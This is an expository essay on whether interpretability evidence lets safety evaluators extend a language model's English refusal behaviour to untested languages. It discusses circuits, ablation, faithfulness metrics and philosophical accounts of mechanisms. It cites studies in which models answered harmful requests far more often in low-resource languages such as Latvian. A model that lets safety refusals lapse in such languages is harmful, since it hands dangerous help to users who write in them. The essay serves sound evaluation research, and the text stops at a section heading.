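# Deciding When a Neural Network Uses the Same Mechanism on New Inputs

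## What a neural network mechanism is and why its sameness matters

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, explain the outputs of trained neural networks by finding the internal parts responsible and working out what those parts do. Philosophers of science call such a set of parts, together with their activities and organization, a mechanism. They have debated what makes something a mechanism since the 1990s, and the debate now matters to people who evaluate AI models. An evaluator can test a model on only a small share of the inputs it will meet in use. To draw conclusions about the rest, the evaluator can argue that the mechanism behind the tested cases also operates in the untested ones, but this requires some account of when two cases involve the same mechanism.

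Suppose an evaluator sends a language model several thousand dangerous requests in English, and the model refuses them all. The evaluator wants to report that the model will also refuse in untested languages, such as Latvian and Twi. The English prompts are the tested inputs, and the prompts in other languages are the new inputs. Philosophers call the behavior that a mechanism explains the mechanism's phenomenon. Here the phenomenon is a pattern in the model's outputs: it refuses whenever a request is dangerous.

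Evaluators are in this position with languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Studies of the tested languages have found different gaps between English and the rest. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, was given 1,400 harmful prompts per language and gave harmful answers to 0.60% of them in English, 0.65% in German and 34.55% in Latvian. For the larger 70B version, the figures were 3.29% in English and 5.64% in Latvian. *Multilingual Joint Testing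 Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models in ten languages by government AI safety institutes, in which safety in every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations (models at particular sampling settings), each run in ten languages, failed most often in English. These studies used different models and prompts, so their percentages are not comparable. But they show that evaluators can't infer from a model's good safety record in English which of these patterns it will follow in other languages.

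Knowledge of what goes on inside the model might close the gap. The evaluator's argument would run like this:

1. On the tested inputs, the model refused dangerous requests.
2. A mechanism M inside the model produced those refusals.
3. M also operates on the new inputs.
4. So the model will refuse dangerous requests on the new inputs.

The inference is reasonable if the premises hold. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, which shaped much of the later philosophical work, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) say that mechanisms mostly work "in the same way under the same conditions". If M runs on Latvian prompts and nothing about Latvian disturbs it, we should expect a refusal.

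Premise 1 is a matter of record, and interpretability experiments can support premise 2. Premise 3 is harder to establish. The argument is needed only when the evaluator has no outputs on the new inputs, so the evaluator has to recognize M there by some other sign. M will not look exactly as it did in English, because different words produce different numbers throughout the network. Some of those differences must be harmless and others must mean that a different mechanism has taken over, and nobody can sort them without a criterion of sameness. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, the internal signal that a request is harmful is nearly the same across languages, while the late parts that turn this signal into a refusal differ by language. Whether one mechanism produces the refusals in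 English and in Tamil therefore depends on whether M is the detection of harm or the whole route from prompt to refusal, and further measurement of the same kind would not settle which definition to use.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that might come next. At each token the model holds a long list of numbers, and each layer in a series adds to those numbers. The additions come mainly from attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which each compute a single number from the information at their own position. A component's outputs on a particular prompt are its activations. These change from prompt to prompt, while the weights, which are set by training, do not. Since all prompts use the same network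 and hardly any two produce the same activations, a useful definition of "the same mechanism" has to require more than a shared network but less than identical activations.

Researchers can use activations to compare languages before the model produces an answer. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) took a model's average activations on harmful English prompts and subtracted its average activations on safe ones. They treat the resulting direction in activation space as the English refusal signal. They then computed the corresponding difference for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and measured how much of the English signal it contained. The share was under 10% for most pairs of language and model. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. If the English signal belongs to M, premise 3 looks doubtful for most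 of these cases.

Oppong and colleagues also suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts in these languages but fail to pass them on to whatever produces refusals. This inference is weaker. Their evidence for the encoding is a very high similarity (0.95 to 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match) between literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same prompts. Both versions are in the same language, so the match does little to show that Twi and English share the concept. The analysis also deliberately excluded the models' answers, so it cannot measure how often they refused.

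A direction in activation space is a trace of a mechanism at one point. To find more of the mechanism's parts, researchers look for circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention head 10 in layer 6, and whose edges are the pathways by which one component affects another. A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces a behavior when the researcher disables the rest of the graph. To find one, the researcher collects prompts that represent a task, scores each edge by how much the output depends on it, and averages the scores over all the prompts. The researcher then keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovers enough of the behavior, generally 80% or more, on held-out prompts. Rai and colleagues point out that the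 averaging assumes the model processes every prompt in the set by one mechanism. Premise 2 therefore already assumes a limited version of premise 3, because an evaluator who speaks of *the* mechanism behind thousands of English refusals has assumed that the same mechanism produces all of them.

Disabling a component means replacing its activation with something uninformative, which researchers call ablation. There are three common choices of replacement:

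- Zero ablation puts in zeros. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) objects that zero has no special meaning for an activation.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation puts in the activation that the component had on some other prompt.

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the last two delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and preserve what is constant. For example, replacing an activation with one from a harmless English request removes the information that the original request is dangerous, but can still preserve the information that the text is English. The choice of replacement can thus affect which parts seem to belong to the circuit.

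Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, in which the researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request but answer a harmless one in nearly the same words. If copying one head's activation from the harmless run into the dangerous run removes the refusal, the refusal depended on that head. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the head's activation from the dangerous run can make the model refuse the harmless request.

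Faithfulness puts a number on how much of the behavior a circuit recovers. Rai and colleagues, following earlier work, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", which *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, glosses as the model with all of its components ablated. The letter m stands for some measure of the behavior, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. For refusals it could be the logit of "Sorry" as the next token minus the logit of "Sure". Suppose this difference is 5 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3.8 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (3.8 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of what the full model adds to the baseline. The score can leave the range from 0 to 1. A circuit with a difference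 of 5.6 would score 1.1, because it favors "Sorry" more strongly than the full model does, and one with a difference of −1.6 would score −0.1.

A faithfulness score of 1.1 is not obviously better than 0.9. *MIB* (2025) points out that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and it replaces the single score with two measures, each taken over many circuit sizes. The first is higher when faithfulness is higher. The second measures how far faithfulness is from 1, which shows how closely the circuit resembles the full model. The second is more useful for predicting what the full model will do.

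An explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly without matching its internal steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a match in outputs behavioral faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation to match the model's internal steps, layer by layer. The formula above measures behavioral faithfulness. Both kinds are relative to a set of inputs, and the paper defines explanatory faithfulness over a given distribution of data. A score of 0.8 on English prompts is therefore evidence for premise 2 but not direct evidence about Latvian prompts.

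### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

A circuit is a list of parts and connections, but philosophers require more of a mechanism. Machamer and colleagues define a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from set-up conditions to finishing conditions. Their stock example is the signal between two nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, which drift across the gap and bind to receptors, and the binding changes the electrical state of the second cell. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. If a mechanism is drawn as A→B→C and the activity behind one of the arrows can't be specified, the explanation has a gap at that arrow. A circuit diagram whose edges show only that one head affects another, but not how, has many such gaps. In the refusal example, the set-up is a prompt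 arriving at a network with certain weights, the finish is a refusal, and a full description would include what each head and neuron contributes in between.

The philosopher Stuart Glennan's earlier definition, from 1996, began with the words "a mechanism underlying a behavior", which tie a mechanism to what it does. Every mechanism is a mechanism *for* some phenomenon, a point that philosophers sometimes call Glennan's Law and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls a truism with consequences. One consequence, as Kaiser explains in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, is that only entities and activities relevant to the phenomenon count as components, though philosophers dispute whether boundaries drawn this way exist in nature. For example, an attention head that keeps Latvian nouns in the right case would not be part of the mechanism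 for refusing dangerous requests, but the same head, doing the same thing, would be part of the mechanism for refusing them in correct Latvian.

The word "mechanism" can also mean either a single run or a type. Each time the model refuses a prompt, a particular chain of events happens inside it once. Philosophers call such a single instance a token, which is unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model reads. A type is what many runs have in common. Premise 3 must be about types, because a run on a Latvian prompt is a different run from any of the English ones and can only be of the same type.

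Talking about types of mechanism brings in regularity, which some definitions of a mechanism require and others don't. Many philosophers now prefer what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a minimal definition, on which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for a phenomenon. They leave out the word "regular" so that the definition covers mechanisms that work only once or irregularly. An evaluator who establishes that M is a mechanism in this minimal sense has learned what produced the observed refusals, but doesn't yet have a reason to expect another refusal. The extension argument therefore needs either the older, stronger definition, which requires regularity, or separate evidence that M works regularly.

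It also needs to know how widely the regularity holds. Machamer and colleagues use the term mechanism schema for an abstract description of a type of mechanism, which leaves out details that can be filled in later. They warn against confusing how abstract a schema is with how widely it applies. The textbook schema for making proteins, from DNA to RNA to protein, holds for most protein synthesis in most species. In some RNA viruses the sequence is just RNA to protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA to DNA to RNA to protein. All three schemas are equally abstract, but the viral ones cover far fewer cases. "The model detects danger and then declines" is also a very abstract schema, but that is no evidence that it applies to inputs in Twi.

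Glennan's Law makes the extension argument look circular. If the phenomenon picks out the mechanism, and the phenomenon is refusal, then M is by definition whatever produces refusals. Machamer and colleagues even include the finishing conditions among the things that identify a mechanism. On that reading, a run of M is complete only if it ends in a refusal, so the evaluator would have to know that the model refuses in Latvian before asserting premise 3, and the argument would assume its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues come close to this circularity. From 1.9 million responses, they found that one statistical factor accounts for most of the variation in refusals. It weighs about seven times as much as the next factor on their main dataset, but only about three times as much on a second. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through "a shared mechanism". They cite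 studies of model internals in support, but their own data consist entirely of responses, so using this "mechanism" to predict refusals would mean predicting refusals from refusals. A single factor in such data shows that models which refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse the others. The same pattern would appear if developers who train thoroughly against one harm also train thoroughly against the rest, whatever the parts inside their models.

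Even if the evaluator could identify M without looking at the outcome, the level of detail at which to describe it could still be arbitrary. Every description of a mechanism has to stop somewhere, and Machamer and colleagues observe that the stopping point depends on the field and its interests: some neurobiologists stop at molecules and others at the behavior of whole animals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this point to neural networks. They question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and they hold that the level that matters most depends largely on what the researchers are trying to do. This is a problem when a safety case depends on a claim of "same mechanism", because an evaluator who can choose the description after seeing the comparison can get whichever answer is convenient. If M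 is described as "detects danger, then declines", English and Latvian refusals will share a mechanism almost regardless of what happens inside the network. If M is described neuron by neuron, they will probably not share one, and two English prompts might not either.

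## Stating the behavior without assuming the conclusion

Because the behavior being explained determines which mechanism we are looking for, a fair comparison between English and Latvian has to begin with how that behavior is worded. The definition of M or the data used to find M can make the comparison circular at this stage.

Definitional circularity arises when the evaluator defines M as whatever produces refusals. "Same mechanism, same behavior" is then true by definition, so it is useless for prediction.

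Selection circularity is harder to notice, because the evaluator has done real experiments. *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) describes how it arises in brain research. Psychologists study response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, with several tasks. In the stop signal task, people press a key when they see a face, unless a stop signal appears first. In the Simon task, they press a button on the left in response to something that appears on the right. To decide whether both tasks measure one ability, researchers ask whether both engage the same brain mechanism. But they find that mechanism by comparing brain activity during a task with activity at rest or during a control task, so they must choose the tasks before they know which parts of the brain are relevant. A different task or control could pick out different parts.

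Interpretability researchers use a dataset to represent the task they are studying. Suppose the evaluator collects English requests for bomb recipes, pairs them with harmless English requests, and searches for the circuit behind the refusals. The circuit may well include an attention head that responds to the word "bomb", but it can't include one that responds only to dangerous requests in Latvian, since no prompt in the dataset would activate it. A high faithfulness score on held-out prompts from the same collection doesn't show whether the model uses the same circuit to refuse Latvian requests.

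Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early twentieth century, seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for small head movements that questioners made without knowing it. As long as the questioner knew the answer, both methods gave the same replies. A scientist who assumed Hans was doing arithmetic, and looked for the mechanism using only questions whose answers the questioner knew, would have found the parts of his brain that track head movements. The scientist would then have wrongly expected Hans to answer correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer.

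The two circles need different remedies. A definitional circle makes the claim about Latvian empty, and only a new definition can fix that. A selection circle leaves the claim meaningful but unsupported, because the evidence comes from one dataset and the circuit may not work elsewhere. Francken and colleagues don't think the circle they describe is vicious. It would be if researchers ended up back at the question they started with, but they can use other tasks to help settle a mechanism's boundaries. An evaluator can similarly find a circuit on bomb recipes and then revise it on requests for malware or stolen passwords.

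### Three wordings of the refusal claim

The difference shows up when the evaluator writes the claim out in full:

1. M is whatever makes the model refuse dangerous requests. M works in every language, so the model will refuse in Latvian.
2. M is the circuit that recovers 80% of the refusal behavior on 5,000 English prompts. This circuit produces the model's refusals, so the model will refuse in Latvian.
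3. The model refuses the dangerous requests among 5,000 English prompts. When it does, heads A and B respond to the danger, and neurons C turn their signal into a higher score for "Sorry". Replacing the activations of A and B with those from a harmless request quiets C and removes the refusal. If A and B also respond to danger in Latvian, and replacing their activations quiets C there too, then M is operating in Latvian, and we should expect a refusal.

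The first wording is viciously circular, because "M works in every language" already includes the claim that the model refuses in Latvian. The second makes a substantive claim, but it generalizes without argument from refusals on 5,000 prompts to "the model's refusals", which is the selection problem. Only the third describes a sign of M that the evaluator can look for before seeing a Latvian answer. It could also turn out to be wrong. A and B may not respond to Latvian prompts, or all the parts may work as they do in English but the model may still comply because something later in the network interferes.

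The third wording would become circular again if the evaluator required that replacing the activations of A and B *removes the refusal* in Latvian, because M could then count as present only where the network refused. On new inputs, the test therefore has to measure only effects inside the network, such as the drop in C.

The evaluator should therefore state the phenomenon over the tested inputs only, and describe the mechanism by its parts and the effects of intervening on them. Neither description should mention outputs on new inputs. Police similarly identify a burglar as "whoever broke into the shop on Monday" but record fingerprints to recognize the same person later. An evaluator who follows this rule may still be unable to learn enough about Latvian runs without already knowing how they end, a difficulty that philosophers call the extrapolator's circle.

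The form in which an evaluator states a phenomenon affects which inputs it covers. In *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, Kaiser and Krickel (2016) found that the literature treats a phenomenon in four ways, as an input-output relation, an end state, a disposition or a behavior. They reject all four and argue that a phenomenon is an object together with a process, event or state it is involved in. They are concerned with what kind of thing a mechanism can constitute, whereas an evaluator needs a phenomenon with a definite range. A disposition such as "the model is disposed to refuse dangerous requests" has no definite range, because it covers every dangerous request anyone might send, including those in Latvian. An end state such as "the reply begins with 'Sorry'" doesn't specify what the model was replying to. An input-output relation over a listed set of prompts covers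 only what the evaluator has observed.

### Which parts count

The third wording relies on a list of parts, and the evaluator needs a reason for putting A, B and C on it. The best-known philosophical test comes from Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which calls it mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it as three conditions that together are enough to show that a component belongs to the mechanism for a behavior:

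- The component is part of the system that shows the behavior.
- Some change to the component's activity changes the behavior.
- Some change to the behavior changes the component's activity.

Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when someone taps its head. To test whether a touch neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism, a scientist can disable the neuron and see whether the worm still backs up when tapped, or stimulate it and see whether the worm backs up without a tap. These are bottom-up experiments, which go from part to whole. In a top-down experiment, the scientist taps the head and records whether the neuron fires.

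Each direction rules out something that the other allows. Craver discusses a memory task in which people see a list of words and later complete the beginnings of those words. Drastically changing someone's heart rate will affect their performance, but doing the task doesn't normally change the heart rate, so the heart fails the third condition. Blood flow in the brain rises during such tasks, but Craver holds that preventing the rise wouldn't stop anyone from performing them, so blood flow fails the second. A language model could contain parts that fail in either way. Ablating a head that tracks word order might break refusals along with everything else, although the head works the same way on harmless requests. Another head might respond to dangerous requests but have no effect on the answer.

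Michael Baumgartner, with Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini, has argued that nothing can pass this test as Craver originally stated it. Craver required ideal interventions, a notion from James Woodward's theory of causation: an ideal intervention on one thing may affect a second thing only by way of the first. Now suppose that an intervention I changes a behavior Ψ, and that Φ is one of the components whose activity changes with it. There are three possibilities:

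- I changes Ψ, which then changes Φ.
- I changes Φ, which then changes Ψ.
- I changes Ψ and Φ separately.

The first two make a whole and its part cause each other, which both sides rule out because a cause must be distinct from its effect. In the third, I reaches Φ without going through Ψ, so it isn't an ideal intervention. The top-down half of the test is therefore impossible. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel puts the result as a dilemma: either being a component of a behavior is a way of causing it, or ideal interventions into mechanisms can't exist.

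In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Piccinini points out that scientists do experiment in both directions, so something must be wrong with either the objection or Craver's statement of the test. Piccinini compares the case to pushing a cart full of groceries. One push moves both the cart and the groceries, and it would be odd to speak of two separate causal paths. Baumgartner replied in the comments that a path in a causal model is an ordered series of variables, so different variables make different paths. Baumgartner also asked which of the argument's five assumptions Piccinini rejected.

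Craver and colleagues avoid the problem by redescribing the experiments. They treat the behavior as a process that runs from an input (the tap) to an output (the backward movement). In the top-down experiment, researchers then intervene on the input and record the neuron. In the bottom-up experiments, they intervene on the neuron and record the output. No one has to intervene on the whole with respect to its part. Together the experiments are meant to show that the neuron lies causally between input and output, an idea Harinen proposed earlier in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014). Krickel offers a related solution in which components interact with earlier and later stages of the behavior. For example, a mouse looking for a hidden platform in a pool turns left, the turn affects its hippocampus, and hippocampal activity then helps it find the platform.

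The reply suits neural networks well. A prompt goes in, logits come out, and the components lie in between. Interpretability researchers intervene on the prompt by replacing a dangerous request with a harmless one, and on a component by ablating or patching it. Baumgartner's impossibility argument doesn't affect either procedure.

Craver and colleagues add a condition that evaluators could adopt directly. The component's activity must be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in both directions. Brushing a worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and stimulating ALML hard enough can kill it, but brushing the head cannot. Similarly, if a researcher amplifies the activation of a language model's attention head to ten times anything a real prompt produces, and the model then refuses, this is poor evidence that the attention head causes refusals in ordinary use.

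Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, raise two further objections. One is that the revised test can show that a part belongs to a mechanism but never that it doesn't. Craver and colleagues accept that a part can belong to a mechanism without passing the test. Removing one kidney, for example, may not disturb the body's water balance because the other compensates, yet both belong to the mechanism. So if a head fails the test, the evaluator can't conclude that it isn't part of M.

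The other objection is more serious for anyone who pools results from many prompts. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system in which all the experiments succeed although the component never carries anything from input to output. Each experiment happens to succeed in a different context. Here is their example adapted to a head H in a model that refuses dangerous requests:

| Kind of prompt | Does danger in the request affect H? | Does H affect the refusal? | Experiment that succeeds |
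|---|---|---|---|
| First | No, H is always on | Yes | Switching H off removes the refusal |
| Second | No, H is always off | Yes | Switching H on produces a refusal |
| Third | Yes | No, another head does the work | A dangerous request turns H on, and the model refuses |

An evaluator who combines the three results will conclude that H transmits the information that a request is dangerous, although it doesn't do so on any prompt. Datasets that mix mechanisms create this risk because the usual way of finding circuits averages over all the prompts. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a stricter test within one stable context. For H, the researcher would hold the other head at the value it has on a harmless request, make the request dangerous, and see whether the refusal still appears. This test works only if the researcher knows the other routes through the network.

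Baumgartner and Casini define a component differently. On their No De-Coupling theory, the components of a behavior are a minimal set of its parts such that every cause of the behavior also changes at least one part in the set, however many more causes researchers consider. This separates components from everything else, but they acknowledge that no finite series of experiments can cover every cause. Krickel raises the same objection to earlier theories of this type and doubts that scientists reason this way. The theory is also awkward for an evaluator, because dangerous requests in Latvian are among the possible causes of refusal. The evaluator would have to generalize to new inputs just to identify the components.

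### Whether scientists find or impose boundaries

Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, argues that the top-down half of Craver's test is redundant for picking out mechanisms, because choosing the phenomenon already does this. The heart seems irrelevant to completing words only because we are comparing one mental performance with another. If we compare completing words with having no mental abilities at all, the heart looks like part of the mechanism. This argument goes a little too far, because researchers who have chosen a comparison still have to find out by experiment which neurons or heads make the difference. But Schindler is right that the description of the phenomenon has to include the comparison.

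For the refusal claim, this choice can decide the answer. If the evaluator compares dangerous English requests with harmless English ones, M excludes the parts that merely process English, because they do the same thing in both cases. If the evaluator compares dangerous English requests with strings of random characters, M includes those parts. M would then be unlikely to operate on Latvian prompts, however the model responded to them.

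Craver accepts that a mechanism's boundaries depend on the phenomenon but denies that this makes them arbitrary. In a passage that Schindler quotes, Craver writes that once someone has specified the phenomenon, "it is then an objective matter" which manipulations make a difference to it. A later article by Craver, on natural kinds, also puts the choice of phenomenon first. Kaiser defends this combination as a form of realism and also attributes it to Glennan. On this view, scientists choose what to explain for their own reasons, but once they have specified it fully enough, the boundary of its mechanism no longer depends on them.

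William Bechtel disagrees, arguing in a 2015 article that Kaiser discusses that mechanisms with definite boundaries don't exist and that scientists impose both the boundaries and the time scale. He cites evidence that many biological processes have no characteristic time scale, so nothing in the process marks where it starts or stops. Kaiser replies that without boundaries there would be no fact about which parts belong to which mechanism, and the world would contain only loose parts and activities.

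William Wimsatt's position lies between these. He holds that in some complex systems, different theoretical perspectives divide the system into parts whose boundaries don't coincide. He still claims to be a realist, though one about a "messy world". A similar situation arises in interpretability with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations down into features that people may be able to interpret. Williams and colleagues note that the same network yields a few coarse features or many fine ones depending on the researcher's settings, and that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one result. They suggest judging such divisions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention.

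An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even if Bechtel is right, the evaluator can't choose what happens when someone ablates head A on a given prompt. The dispute matters more when two evaluators divide the same network differently, and one reports that English and Latvian share a mechanism while the other reports that they don't. A realist can say that they specified different phenomena or that one of them is mistaken. On Wimsatt's view, both divisions may be legitimate. Either way, each evaluator should state the prompts, the comparison and the boundary before looking at any Latvian runs, and the better division for a safety claim is the one whose predictions hold up.

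### Redescribing the behavior

A description fixed in advance may still need revision, because research on a mechanism sometimes shows that scientists had described the phenomenon badly. Bechtel and Robert Richardson call this correction "reconstituting the phenomenon". For example, people first described the horse Clever Hans as answering arithmetic questions and later as responding to head movements. Remembering may need to be split into more than one phenomenon. Psychologists measure it both by having people memorize a list of words and by having them recall a childhood experience, but Francken and colleagues cite evidence that these tasks activate partly different brain regions.

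Kompella and Mahajan found that languages share Sarvam-30B's harm signal but not the later route to refusal, which could justify a similar split. An evaluator might replace "refusing dangerous requests" with two phenomena, recognizing danger and declining to help. This would improve the description because it leads to a new prediction, that the model will probably recognize a dangerous request in an untested Indian language even if it goes on to answer.

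The same move can also save a claim that has failed. Suppose the evaluator had predicted that Llama 3.1 8B would refuse in Latvian, where it in fact often gave harmful answers. The evaluator might respond that the phenomenon was really "refusal in widely used languages" and that M still explains it. If evaluators could always redefine the phenomenon to exclude failures, no prediction could fail.

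An evaluator who claims that the model uses different mechanisms in English and Latvian needs to find an internal difference that matters. Francken and colleagues note that no two instances of a biological mechanism are physically identical, and that if every small difference justified a split, each instance would be its own kind. The same is true of runs of a language model, so an evaluator who searches after a failure will always find some difference. If heads A and B hardly respond to danger in Latvian, and copying their activations from the matching English run restores the refusal, the evaluator has a reason for the split beyond the failed prediction. The new description should also rule something out. For example, it might imply that the model will comply in any language in which A and B hardly respond to danger. The original prediction still failed, and a safety report should record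 that.

Evaluators can avoid some of these revisions by studying the behavior more closely at the start. Williams and colleagues think behavioral studies reveal which phenomena need explaining and limit which mechanisms are plausible, so they consider the common contrast between mechanistic and behavioral research misleading. They recommend looking for unexpected behavior in edge cases, patterns of breakdown, and errors typical of a particular algorithm. Behavioral tests exposed Clever Hans's method, for example. For refusals, an evaluator could try harmless questions that contain alarming words ("How do I kill a Python process?") and dangerous requests in bland language. If the model refuses the first and answers the second, "refuses dangerous requests" is inaccurate even as a plain English description of its behavior.

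Following this advice leaves fewer inputs to make predictions about, because every prompt whose output helps the evaluator describe the behavior or draw the boundary of M becomes a tested input. An evaluator who has used Latvian answers this way can still make a prediction about Twi, but has to report the Latvian results as observations.

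## Choosing how much detail the description of a mechanism has

An evaluator who has worded the refusal claim carefully still has to decide how much detail to include in the description of M, which is called the description's grain. The description could be "detects danger, then declines", a set of attention heads, or a list of neurons with their exact activations. The grain determines which prompts count as cases of the same mechanism, and so which test results the evaluator may combine.

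Suppose the evaluator sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests, 100 in each of 30 languages, and the model refuses them all. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the requests are independent and the model fails on a share p of them, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

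Under the coarse description, all 3,000 requests test the same mechanism, and the bound is about 0.1%. A finer description might include the late route from harm signal to refusal, which Kompella and Mahajan found to differ by language. Each language could then be its own class, with 100 tests and a bound of about 3%. To lower the bound to 0.1% in every class, the evaluator would need 3,000 tests per language, or 90,000 in total.

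The fine description also covers fewer new inputs. If Twi is not among the 30 languages, a dangerous request in Twi still belongs to the same class as the 3,000 tested ones under the coarse description, so the evaluator can predict a failure rate of at most 0.1%. The evaluator can't predict anything about Twi under the fine description, because Twi is then a separate class with no tests.

But the coarse description can lump together computations that fail at different rates. Suppose that 2,970 of the 3,000 requests are in English and 30 are in Latvian, that the model again refuses them all, and that half of the dangerous requests in deployment will be in Latvian. The pooled bound is still 0.1%, but the bound for Latvian alone, from 30 tests, is 9.5%. If the model failed on 9.5% of Latvian requests and never in English, it would fail on 0.095% of requests in the test mix, which fits the pooled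 bound. In deployment it would fail on 4.75%, nearly 50 times the pooled bound. If it instead failed on 5% of Latvian requests and never in English, it would still have about a 21% chance of refusing all 30 Latvian test requests, so the evaluator could miss a 2.5% failure rate in deployment without much bad luck.

The pooled bound is correct for requests drawn from the same mix as the tests. To apply it to a different mix, the evaluator has to assume that English and Latvian requests fail at the same rate. A shared mechanism is supposed to justify that assumption, but a description of M that is too coarse to separate the two languages can't justify it.

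### The missing rule for the right amount of detail

Philosophers of mechanism agree that a good explanation has neither too much detail nor too little. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that they have no principled rule for finding the right amount. For example, textbooks explain how a nerve cell releases neurotransmitters in response to other neurotransmitters by describing receptors, channels and the movement of ions. Someone could instead divide the cell into four large chunks and say that a change in the first causes a change in the second, and so on until the last one releases neurotransmitters. This account has organized parts and gets the causal order right, but it explains almost nothing. Franklin-Hall calls this a carving error, which differs from a zooming error, such as describing the cell atom by atom.

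The usual requirements on parts don't exclude the quarter-neurons. Craver requires that a component have a stable cluster of properties and exist under normal conditions, and that scientists be able to detect it in several independent ways and manipulate it to affect other things. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons meet all four requirements and also pass the mutual manipulability test. Some mechanists advise describing a system one level below the phenomenon, but they define that level as the mechanism's immediate components, so the advice only helps if we can already tell components from mere pieces. They also need to explain why the description should stop there. If describing a system's parts improves an explanation, describing the parts of those parts should improve it further.

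An evaluator can also guarantee that a language model's refusals share a mechanism by describing the model coarsely. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which an evaluator could divide into four blocks of eight. A dangerous request changes what each block computes, and replacing a block's output with its output on a harmless request can remove the refusal. Every prompt in every language passes through the same four blocks, so under this description English and Latvian refusals must share a mechanism.

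Franklin-Hall also considers the reply that good parts are simply the ones scientists accept, and rejects it because it describes scientific practice without explaining it. The reply would also be of little use in interpretability, where researchers disagree about what the parts are. Franklin-Hall's objection concerns what makes an explanation good, but an evaluator wants a prediction and can reject descriptions that don't help make one. The four-block description doesn't help, since it would hold whether or not the model refused in Latvian. This criterion rules out some unsuitable levels of detail but still leaves many candidates.

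### Comparing both sides at the same grain

An evaluator can also go wrong by changing the level of detail partway through a comparison. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, found this mistake in a well-known argument that one mental state can go with many different brain states. Philosophers had argued that humans and octopuses both get hungry although their brains are very different. Bechtel and Mundale reply that this argument describes hunger very abstractly, which makes it the same in both species, but describes the brains in fine detail. The brains may also match if we describe them as coarsely as the hunger, and the hunger differs if we include what each animal eats and how it looks for food.

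For refusals, the most tempting version of this mistake is to describe successes at one level of detail and failures at another. Suppose a model refuses in English and German but not in Latvian. An evaluator might describe the German case coarsely, as another instance of detecting danger and declining, and then cite differences between individual neurons as evidence that Latvian uses a different mechanism. But German probably differs from English in many individual neurons too. The comparison can support a conclusion only if the evaluator uses the same level of detail for every pair of languages.

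Bechtel and Mundale add that the right level of detail depends on the purpose of the comparison. Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century map of the human brain has 47 numbered areas, and he gave matching areas in other species the same numbers. Later researchers found 32 areas in the macaque's visual cortex alone, though most of that cortex lies within three of Brodmann's areas. Bechtel and Mundale think broad categories have let neuroscientists make powerful predictions about the effects of damage to an area across individuals and species. A finer map is better for tracing how visual information moves from one area to the next.

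They advise the evaluator to keep the level of detail constant, but don't specify which level. It is also unclear how to match levels of detail between descriptions of different kinds of things. "Refuses" is a coarse description of a model's output, but nobody has a scale for judging whether a list of ten heads or 200 neurons is equally coarse.

### Keeping the distinctions that make a difference

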